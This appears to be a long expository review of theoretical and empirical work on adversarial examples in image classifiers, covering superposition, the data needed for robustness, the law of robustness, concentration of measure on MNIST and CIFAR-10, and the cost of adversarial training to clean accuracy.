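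Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and each changes by 0.1. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and the target typically moves by about 0.05, but an attacker who chooses the signs so that they all push the same way can move it by 0.5.

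Gorton and Lewis trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to control superposition in a real network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to separate a network's activity into individual features. It worked better on the more robust networks, which suggests that they had less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and Gorton and Lewis say they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability superposition explains. If it is the main cause, making a network more robust unavoidably reduces the number of features it has room for.

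### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a training set large enough for accuracy can be far too small for robustness. In their main model, an example has a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and its input is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + σg

Here θ is a fixed vector with d coordinates and Euclidean length √d, g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the amount of noise. In the simplest case, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. A classifier can add up weak evidence from all d coordinates, so it can still work when the noise in each coordinate is much larger than 1.

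To learn from n examples, we average y·x over them. This gives a list of weights w, which equals θ plus noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate. The classifier then answers with the sign of w·x. For a new example with label +1, this score averages about d, and its spread is σ times the length of w. The error rate is therefore about

Φ(−√d / (σ√(1 + σ²/n))).

With d = 10,000, σ = 6.5 and a single training example, this comes to 1%.

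An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.25 does the most damage by moving each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. After one training example, most of each weight is noise, and that sum is about 52,500. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 13,100, more than the average score of 10,000 before the attack, and the error rate rises from 1% to 77%. With six training examples, much of the noise in the weights averages out, and the error rate under attack falls to about 1%.

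In general, accuracy needs one example however large d is, provided that σ grows no faster than d^(1/4). If the attacker can change each coordinate by ε, the averaging method needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. When σ grows at that rate, no other method can do much better, because any learning algorithm given fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples has an error rate of nearly 50% under attack. The weights θ would still give a robust classifier, but the data are not enough to find it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) notes that later work extended the result from the ℓ∞ norm to other measures of distance.

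Schmidt and colleagues' result is more compatible with the spheres result than they suggest. They say that a few training examples can bring the ordinary error rate in their models essentially to zero and still leave a large error rate under attack, whereas on the spheres a small ordinary error rate leads to a large one under attack. But in the calculation above, going from one example to six also reduces the ordinary error rate, from 1% to about 3 in 100 million. The straight-line distance from a typical input to the boundary grows from 15 to 35, exactly as the linear formula −σΦ⁻¹(μ) predicts. A model would get a perfect score on a test set of 10,000 images long before its ordinary error rate was low enough for robustness.

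Once it had more data, the classifier became robust through plain averaging, without any special training, which fits the generalisation view. But the theorem undermines the practice of using the ordinary test score to judge whether there is enough data. It also links attacks to distribution shift, because its proof applies the same change to every input in a class. The same limit therefore holds if nobody tampers with individual inputs but the whole class shifts by that amount between training and use.

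Experiments on images showed a similar gap. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified essentially all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of test images correctly when there was no attack. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

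The extra data is not always necessary. In a second model, every coordinate of the input is either +1 or −1, like a pixel that is pure white or pure black. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding cancels any change smaller than 1. Adding a similar step to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images they needed. It made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many values. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that real images may have less noise than their main model, and that building more prior knowledge into a network could make up for missing data.

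### The law of robustness

The argument about model size comes from Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). It concerns the Lipschitz constant, L, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a classifier's score is m above the point where its answer changes, no change to the input smaller than m/L can alter the answer. A small L therefore guarantees robustness, but a large L means only that nearby errors are possible.

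Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples with d dimensions each. The law states that if it fits the training labels more closely than their noise would allow an honest rule to do, then, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely it fits,

L ≥ about √(nd/p).

With as many parameters as examples, L must be at least about √d. To keep L near 1, the model needs about nd parameters, or d times as many. The law rests on three assumptions:

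- The labels contain some noise that no rule could predict from the inputs.
- The inputs have a strong form of concentration of measure, or come from a mixture of sources that do.
- The parameters are not enormous, and a small change to them makes only a small change to the function.

The proof starts with a single function, chosen before the data are drawn. Because of concentration, a function with a small L has nearly the same value at almost every input, so it can hardly be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another. The probability that it fits n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

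Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' tests of MNIST networks of different sizes, but called the comparison highly speculative. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and if they vary in only 15 to 150 independent ways, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while networks trained for robustness on it at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

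The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension, which it takes to be between about 700 and 7,000. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, that would give only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. They warn that such estimates may not suit their law, because data squeezed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

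Size alone does not make a model robust, either. Bubeck and Sellke show that roughly nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit by placing a small bump at each training point, with its height set to the point's label. This function fits the training data perfectly, but it is useless for prediction because in high dimensions almost every new input is too far from the training points to be on a bump, and the function outputs zero there. Bubeck and Sellke also note that the law does not apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise.

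They called the link between their law and robust generalisation, meaning accuracy under attack on new inputs, a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it. Let s² be the noise in the labels and t the training error without an attack, both as averages of squares. If an attacker can move each input by ε, the error under attack on new inputs exceeds the error under attack on the training data by at least

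s² − (√t + Lε)².

With s² = 0.10, t = 0.01 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06. So a smooth model that has fitted the noise will look more robust on its training data than it is on new inputs.

More and colleagues derive a minimum for L from this gap. Over all smooth functions, the minimum grows only as n^(1/d), the rate Wu, Huang and Zhang had found without assuming concentration. For MNIST's 60,000 images and 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so this minimum hardly depends on the amount of data. If they consider only functions with a low error under attack, the minimum also depends on ε. Neither minimum depends on the number of parameters, which would enter only with a further assumption such as concentration. Their work therefore does not show that larger models are more accurate on new inputs under attack.

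The strength of the concentration also matters. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves that the law holds under weaker concentration, but with the full bound only while the number of parameters is not too many times the number of examples. Beyond that point, the bound guarantees only that a smooth fit needs about n√d parameters, instead of nd. For 784-pixel images, that is 28 times fewer. Peter also cites 2023 work on a type of model that stays fragile however large it gets.

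### Where the four arguments meet the spheres

None of the four contradicts the spheres theorem, which holds for every possible error set on a sphere. They can conflict only with the conclusion that "Adversarial Spheres" draws for the spheres, that only a lower ordinary error rate can make adversarial examples rarer, and with attempts to extend this conclusion to photographs.

The arguments about data and model size are compatible with the spheres theorem. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, robustness improves as ordinary error falls to levels that no practical test could measure. The law of robustness relies on the same kind of concentration as the theorem. The law does not apply to the spheres dataset, because the labels there have no noise. That is why a quadratic network with 500,002 parameters could learn a perfect rule from 50 million points in 500 dimensions, although the number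 of points times the dimension is 25 billion.

Goodfellow's dissent is compatible with the theorem but conflicts with using the error rate as the main measure of security. In the spheres experiment, for example, the ReLU network made no mistakes in 20 million random tests but still had an error within 0.18 of a typical point.

Only the argument from fragile features really conflicts with extending the conclusion to photographs. In Crawford's tests, the network trained on filtered images made more ordinary errors than the standard network, 15.5% against 5.9%, but was right far more often under small attacks. If geometry allows errors to be that far from ordinary photographs at the higher error rate, it must allow them to be at least as far away at the lower one. The standard network's errors were therefore closer to ordinary photographs than geometry required.

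## Whether real images behave like the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues' theorem covers only the spheres, so they tested whether any similar limit could hold for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They constructed a small set of errors that is far from most digits, which shows that here too errors can be rare without being close to most images.

### A half-space of wrong answers

The best error sets on the sphere are caps, the parts of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Gilmer and colleagues therefore looked for a good half-space, the region on one side of such a cut, in MNIST. They used the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most, and placed the cut at right angles to it so that 1% of the training digits lay beyond. About 1% of the test digits lay beyond it too, and the average test digit was 6.59 away from the half-space.

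| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Average distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Errors of an ordinary network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Errors of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Half-space along a direction of little variation | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The first row rules out any theorem for MNIST that would force the average distance below 6.59 at a 1% error rate. The ordinary network's errors were at about a fifth of that distance, whereas the networks trained on the spheres came close to their limit. (Both networks' distances are estimates from attacks, and Gilmer and colleagues expected the true figure for the adversarially trained network to be somewhat below 5.0.)

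This supports much of the worst-case view. The adversarially trained network made twice as many ordinary errors as the other, but its errors were nearly four times as far from typical digits. So on MNIST it is possible to move errors further away without making them rarer, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. The half-space doesn't show that training could produce such a set of errors, and no real network misreads only the digits beyond one flat boundary.

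The difference arises because MNIST is stretched, meaning that it varies more in some directions than in others. About 100 of its 784 directions account for most of its variation. A sphere varies equally in all directions, so all half-spaces with the same error rate are equally far from a typical point. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, proved a version of the isoperimetric inequality for stretched normal distributions. For straight-line distance, the inequality that Ford and colleagues applied to noisy images still holds if σ is replaced by s, the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation. At an error rate μ below one half, the median distance to the nearest error is therefore at most −sΦ⁻¹(μ), which is 2.33s when μ is 1%. The distance reaches this limit when the errors fill a half-space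 whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation.

If the data are spread equally in every direction and a typical point has length 1, s is 1/√n and the limit is the same as for the sphere. With 784 dimensions, that makes s 0.036 and the limit 0.083. If one direction instead holds a tenth of the total variance, s is √0.1, or 0.32, and the limit rises to 0.74. Adding dimensions would not lower it as long as that direction kept its tenth. The limit depends on how evenly the variance is spread across the dimensions, which the number of dimensions alone does not determine.

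The same formula gives an estimate of how stretched MNIST is. If the digits were normally distributed along both of the directions in the table, the standard deviations would be about 2.8 and 0.023, a ratio of roughly 125. The half-space in the last row contains only 1 digit in 10,000, yet the average digit is 0.084 from it. Stretching therefore raises the greatest possible distance to the errors, but it also leaves many directions in which a classifier can have very rare errors that are very close to typical images. An engineer who knows only the error rate is partly back in the position of the one with the blot and the dots, because the distance to the errors again depends on where they lie.

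### Theorems for other kinds of data

Several groups have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for much wider families of data than the two spheres. Each proof requires the data to be spread out in some way.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a smooth generative model. This is a function that turns a list of d normally distributed numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and turns similar lists into similar images. Suppose that two lists a distance t apart always give images at most Lt apart, and that the classifier puts no more than half of the images in any one class. Then the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

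1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality for normal data to the latent vectors, then uses the generator's smoothness to extend the result to the images. At η = 2L the share is 83%. If we scale the images to the typical length of their latent vectors, a typical image has length about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is a fifth of the image's length when d is 100, and a fiftieth when d is 10,000.

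*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* has a theorem for images as points in a cube, with every colour value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube would have a density of 1. If the classifier gives that class less than half of the cube, the share of its inputs that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within ε is at least

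1 − U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

If each of ten classes filled a tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10, and at least 93% of inputs would either be misclassified already or lie within a distance of 1 of an input that is classified differently. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. In a cube with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image, two random points are about 23 apart, so a distance of 1 is small.

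*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) gives the most general result. It covers any classifier that makes some errors on data with strong concentration of measure, such as the sphere or the round normal distribution. Its theorem nearly restates the definition of concentration. For a given error rate and distance ε, the share of inputs within ε of an error is at least the smallest share that lies within ε of any set of that size.

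| Source | What it assumes about the data | Which classifiers it covers | Definition of an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function makes them from normally distributed numbers | Any, even a perfect one, if no class exceeds half of the images | Prediction change |
| *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* | They have strong concentration of measure | Any with a nonzero error rate | Error region |
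| *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* | They fill a cube with no extremely dense regions | Any, even a perfect one, for classes with less than half of the cube | Prediction change |

None of these theorems comes with evidence that photographs meet its assumption. Fawzi and colleagues did calculate what theirs would imply for CIFAR-10, using an image generator with 100 latent numbers as a stand-in for the real source of the pictures. Even the most robust classifier the theorem allows would change its label for a quarter of the images under changes no longer than 10% of a typical image's length. In practice, an attack needed changes of only 0.02% of that length to reach a quarter of the images on a standard network, a Wide ResNet, and 0.2% on an adversarially trained one. The networks were therefore 500 times and 50 times more fragile than the theorem required. Part of this gap may arise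 because the estimate of the generator's smoothness was conservative, which would make the theorem's limit on robustness too generous, but much of the 500-fold difference remains unexplained.

Part of the gap comes from images that the generator could never produce. When Fawzi and colleagues confined the attack to images within the generator's range, the same Wide ResNet withstood changes about 30 times as large. They also prove that this part of the gap can be removed in principle by first replacing the classifier's input with the nearest image that the generator can make. The classifier then keeps its accuracy and withstands arbitrary changes at least half as large as the confined changes it withstood before, though in practice this needs a very good generator.

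They also apply the theorem to people, since it covers every classifier and a person sorting pictures is one. If natural images came from a smooth generator with very many latent variables, tiny changes would fool people too. If people are not fooled this way, as most work on the subject assumes, then natural images do not come from such a generator. With 100 latent variables there is no contradiction, because the theorem's limit on robustness is still large enough to be compatible with human vision.

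### Measuring concentration in real datasets

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to check the assumption directly. They looked for the error set of a given size that had the fewest images within the allowed distance of it. No computer can search every possible set, so they searched only simple shapes. For changes limited per pixel, they covered the densest clusters of training images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. For straight-line distance, they used a handful of balls centred on training images as the error set. In both cases they measured the results on test images.

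A search like this can only overestimate how concentrated the data are, because a better shape may exist. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value if the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates. This table compares their box sets with the networks of Mądry and colleagues, at similar error rates:

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Box set: errors | Box set: errors within reach | Trained network: errors | Trained network: errors under attack |
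|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the trained network was close to the best that the team could construct. On CIFAR-10, the attack added 40 percentage points to the network's error rate, of which at most 15 could be due to concentration. The sets found for straight-line distance left even more room for more robust networks. On CIFAR-10, one set held 5.14% of the images, and expanding it to include every image within a distance of 0.49 raised that share to only 5.83%. On MNIST, expanding a set by a distance of 1.5 raised its share of the digits from 1.08% to 2.12%, while the most robust network of the time for this kind of attack failed on 20%.

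Prescott and colleagues then showed that even these estimates were too pessimistic. They searched among half-spaces, for which the distance to any image has a simple formula, and needed about a tenth as many images for a stable answer. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the earlier method gave an estimate that a classifier with about 5% errors could be robust on about 82% of images. Searching half-spaces raised that estimate to more than 93%. The limit would be about 95% even without concentration, because the classifier already gets 5% of images wrong, so concentration lowers it by about two points at most.

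A half-space of errors shows how this is possible. Suppose a classifier got the brightest 5% of pictures wrong and all others right. An attacker who may change each colour value by up to 8/255 could raise a picture's average brightness by at most that much, about 3% of the scale, so only pictures already that close to the brightness cutoff would be at risk.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration should not count as the main cause of adversarial examples on MNIST and CIFAR-10. So the strict version of the spheres argument, in which any classifier with this error rate must be about this fragile, fails for these datasets. The finding doesn't affect Ford and colleagues' measurements of flat boundaries near clean images, because they measured networks that people actually train.

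An obvious objection to the brightness example is that no sensible classifier would make those errors. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, develop this into a criticism of the whole approach, including their own earlier work. Concentration does not depend on the labels, so shuffling them would leave the estimate unchanged. In a dataset with two round normal clusters, one for each class, the best error set is a half-space at the far end of one cluster, on the side away from the other class. The inputs there are the easiest to classify, and a trained classifier makes its errors between the clusters instead.

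To find more realistic error sets, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They define an image's label uncertainty as

1 − (share who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If everyone agrees with the official label, the uncertainty is 0. If 60% choose the official label, cat, and 30% choose dog, it is 0.7. If everyone agrees on a different label, it is 2. The images that the best classifiers got wrong had much higher average uncertainty than random sets of images. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only among error sets with at least that much uncertainty, and their estimates of the best possible robustness were much lower than before. They suggest that images with uncertain labels explain the vulnerability of the best adversarially trained networks better than concentration does, and that a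 deployed classifier could decline to answer on such images.

I think the criticism is right about the half-spaces, but the new limit is no longer a fact about geometry alone. Its threshold for uncertainty comes from the errors of existing networks, so it applies only to classifiers that keep making similar mistakes. A future network that handled ambiguous pictures better would not be subject to it. The limit is still useful to know, and it gives some support to the generalisation view, since both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack depended heavily on how uncertain the labels were.

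### How much space a class may fill

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, ask what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. They observe that people classify natural images quite robustly, and conclude that the impossibility theorems cannot apply to those images.

Their necessary condition concerns volume. Suppose the data lie inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and some classifier is right on all but a share δ of inputs even after any change of length up to ε. Then for at least one class there is a region S that contains at least 1 − δ of the class and has

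volume of S ≤ C · e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of everything that the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, every class has such a region, though it may contain a slightly smaller share of the class.

The proof relies on the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional shape's volume is near its edge. A robust input must be at least ε from the edge of its class's region. If that region were a ball of radius 1 and ε were 0.1, the robust inputs would all lie in a ball of radius 0.9. The smaller ball has 73% of the larger ball's volume in three dimensions, but only about 10⁻²³ of it in 500 dimensions. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a standard result about volumes, extends this to regions of any shape.

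The condition is weaker than it seems. Pal and colleagues also assume that no allowed change can take an input outside the ball of radius 1, so all the data lie at least ε from its surface, in a region whose volume is already exponentially small. The condition becomes demanding only when the region the class occupies is much smaller than the ball. They acknowledge a related limitation with the example of a dataset of 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" is very robust on this dataset, but its existence shows little about how compact the classes are.

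Small volume is not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. The sufficient condition also requires the classes to be separated. Each class must have a region that contains at least 1 − δ of it, and at most a share γ of any class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier can then assign each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, and it fails under attack on at most δ + γ of inputs.

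One example puts both classes on a single sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 radians of the north pole, with its points spread evenly over that range of angles. The second covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class is so dense near the pole that the theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* guarantees nothing about it. A flat cut at 0.1 radians classifies every point correctly, but an attacker who can move points by 0.01 radians can push a tenth of the first class across it. In 500 dimensions, the second class has practically no points near the pole, so moving the cut to 0.2 radians would protect that tenth while misclassifying almost none of the second class.

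The concentric spheres also meet the sufficient condition, yet most of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on them had errors close to typical points. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists for data that meet this condition, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that ordinary training will find it.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Most tests on real images use small ones, and a comparison between MNIST and ImageNet changes the subject matter along with the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separated the two in June 2026 by shrinking the same pictures to several sizes. They used three collections:

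- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

They first measured how much space each class takes up. For every class they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the principal components, and calculated

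λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n.

A class with a given λ fits in a box of volume e^(−λn), so even if λ stayed constant, the volume would shrink exponentially as dimensions were added. Between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels, the class average of λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 on VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB. For VegSeed, the typical side of the box (the geometric mean) fell from 45% of a colour value's range to about 5%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such classes "localised". Pal and colleagues call them "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure.

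The increase may be partly an artefact. Fitting a box in n dimensions requires more than n images, and the original VegSeed and Food-30 collections had only a few hundred per class. The team therefore made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, nearly as many as there are images in a class, and principal components fitted to so few images underestimate the width of the box's narrowest sides. This would add only about 0.4 to λ if the images were independent and normally distributed, but altered copies of the same few hundred photographs are far from independent.

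Even at the lowest values of λ, the theorem for the cube is useless here. A class that fits in a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere, and the theorem then guarantees nothing unless the mean squared change per colour value exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.8, the typical change would have to be about half the range from black to white, whereas real attacks change each value by about 1% or less.

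Attacks became easier as the resolution rose, whereas they should have become harder if compact classes made robustness easy. For each collection and size, the team trained 16 networks, 192 in all, combining four designs with four options: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or removal of noise from it. They used PGD to look for the smallest change that would fool each network on each image it had classified correctly. The table gives, for the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per colour value, in millionths, that was enough to fool it on 90% of those images. The figure in brackets is the same change as a total straight-line distance.

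| Collection | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 (2.9) | 100 (2.2) | 73.6 (3.8) | 43.2 (4.6) |
| Food-30 | 316 (2.0) | 149 (2.7) | 86.5 (4.1) | 56.8 (5.2) |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 (0.9) | 37.5 (1.4) | 6.48 (1.1) | 3.08 (1.2) |

From the smallest image size to the largest, the mean squared change per colour value fell by a factor of 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB. The total distance rose on the first two and stayed near 1 on the third. The change per colour value is the better guide to how visible an attack is. A picture with 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many colour values as one with 64, so distances between different pictures grow about sixfold, while the attacks grew much less.

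The measurements lie between the two cases from the start of the section. If the pictures were round like the sphere and the networks stayed at the limit with a constant error rate, the total distance would stay the same and the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. If one direction always kept the same share of the variance, the limit on the mean squared change would not fall at all.

The networks for larger pictures were also typically more accurate on unaltered pictures, so lower ordinary error came with less robustness per colour value. This seems to conflict with the expectation that accuracy and robustness improve together, but it is not a clean test because the resolution also changed.

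Training made a bigger difference than resolution. On Food-30 at the largest size, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 withstood a mean squared change 33 times as large as the undefended one. At that size, it was also harder to fool, per colour value, than the undefended network at the smallest size.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer. They prove that, for data spread over a cube, the extra change a targeted attack needs compared with an untargeted one becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows. On Food-30, the mean squared change for a targeted attack was 3.6 times that for an untargeted one at the smallest size and 2.6 times at the largest. On ResynthDB, the ratio was 3.5 at the smallest size and 3.9 at the largest. The theorem assumes that no class is extremely dense anywhere, which the team's own boxes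 contradict, so its agreement with two of the three collections may be a coincidence.

The cause of the main trend remains open. The theorem for the cube would predict it, but the theorem's assumption fails. Localisation allows for a robust classifier but doesn't guarantee one, because the classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check this for real photographs. The trend could come from high-dimensional geometry, from the way photographs are distributed or, since all 192 classifiers were neural networks, from something these networks have in common.

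Localisation does not completely rule out the geometric explanation. The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues still holds for the concentric spheres, which are surfaces with no volume, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat localisation as a violation of all the theorems based on concentration. The stretched shape of MNIST and CIFAR-10 is better evidence against the explanation, because it lets errors lie far from most images. The measurements of that shape cover only small images at a single resolution, so they do not show whether larger photographs are stretched enough to allow the same.

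## What training against attacks gains and costs

In the resolution experiments, adversarial training changed a network's robustness far more than image size did. On CIFAR-10, it can raise accuracy under attack from almost zero to about 75%. It usually lowers accuracy on clean images too, and researchers disagree about whether that loss is inevitable.

### Accuracy under attack so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image models with AutoAttack. Its main CIFAR-10 test lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, and its ImageNet test allows 4/255. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under PGD in 2017. Carmon and colleagues' 2019 model scores 59.5% on the leaderboard. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a larger network from 2020 at 65.9%, with 91.1% accuracy on clean images, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists a 2023 network at 71.1%.

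Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that predict accuracy under attack from the size of the model and the amount and quality of the training data. They showed that earlier record holders had divided their computing power badly between model and data. With a better division, they trained a network that reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack and 94% on clean images. But the formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, and that even approaching this level by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

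Bartoldson's team then showed people the attacked images that had fooled its best network. The team estimated that people would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer showed what their labels said. A network that changes its answer on those images has made no mistake under the error-region definition, so a perfect score on this test is not a sensible goal.

Later in 2024, Amini and colleagues raised the records to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet with *MeanSparse*, a method that suppresses small variations in the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. Those records may still stand. *VanillaBench*, a comparison from July 2026, draws on 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all dating from 2018 to 2024. Much of the newer work tries instead to reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images.

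### The loss on clean images

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by training one CIFAR-10 network design against attacks of several sizes. Each row of the table uses the same attack size for training and testing.

| Largest change per colour value | Ordinary network: clean | Ordinary network: attacked | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: attacked |
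|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% |

Training against larger attacks lowers clean accuracy more. Filling half of each training batch with unaltered images raised clean accuracy in the last row to 84.7%, but accuracy under attack fell to 37.6%. On MNIST, training against changes of up to 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 29% to 95%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99.3%.

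The size of the loss also depends on which models are compared. *VanillaBench* points out that comparing a robust model with the best ordinary models on a public leaderboard mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in network design. A fair test compares two networks of the same design, as Tsipras and colleagues did.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss may be inevitable, and prove that it is for one artificial dataset. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a normal random number with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

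Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier must use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. The attacker leaves the reliable feature alone and shifts each weak one by 0.06 towards the other class, so that its mean becomes −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of an input with the opposite label, and a classifier that averages them is right only 0.13% of the time.

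The limit on robust accuracy follows from this swap, and it holds for every possible classifier. Let u be the error rate on ordinary inputs whose reliable feature is right, and v the error rate on ordinary inputs whose reliable feature is wrong. The overall error rate is

δ = pu + (1 − p)v.

Take an input with label +1 whose reliable feature is correctly +1. After the attack, it is indistinguishable from an ordinary input with label −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. The correct answers to the two are opposite, so the classifier gets the attacked inputs right exactly as often as it gets the ordinary ones wrong, which is v. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked inputs whose reliable feature is wrong is u. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

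pv + (1 − p)u, which is at most δ · p/(1 − p).

The last step holds because p is at least one half. When p = 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

The 19% figure can be worked out by counting inputs. Out of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the reliable feature is right on 9,500 and wrong on 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes. It is most robust if all 100 are among the 500, where the reliable feature disagrees with the weak ones and the classifier follows the reliable feature 20% of the time. An attack makes the features disagree on the other 9,500 inputs too. If the classifier still follows the reliable feature 20% of the time, it gets 1,900 of them right, or 19% of the total.

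| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches the 95% in the first row. Every further gain in ordinary accuracy lowers the limit.

Unlike in Schmidt and colleagues' result on data needs, more data would not help here. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and slightly stronger weak features, a standard linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss gets over 99% of ordinary inputs right but under 1% of attacked ones. When trained on the loss under attack, it does not use the weak features and gets 95% of both right. On this dataset, then, lowering the ordinary error rate makes a classifier less robust, which contradicts the claim that low test error is enough for robustness.

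### Why the spheres limit still holds

Under the spheres theorem, a lower error rate permits a greater distance to the nearest error, while Tsipras and colleagues show a lower error rate going with less robustness. Ford and colleagues explain that these results need not conflict, because current networks may be well below whatever limit on that distance applies to photographs. A network well below its limit can move its errors further away while making more of them, as Mądry and colleagues' network did on MNIST.

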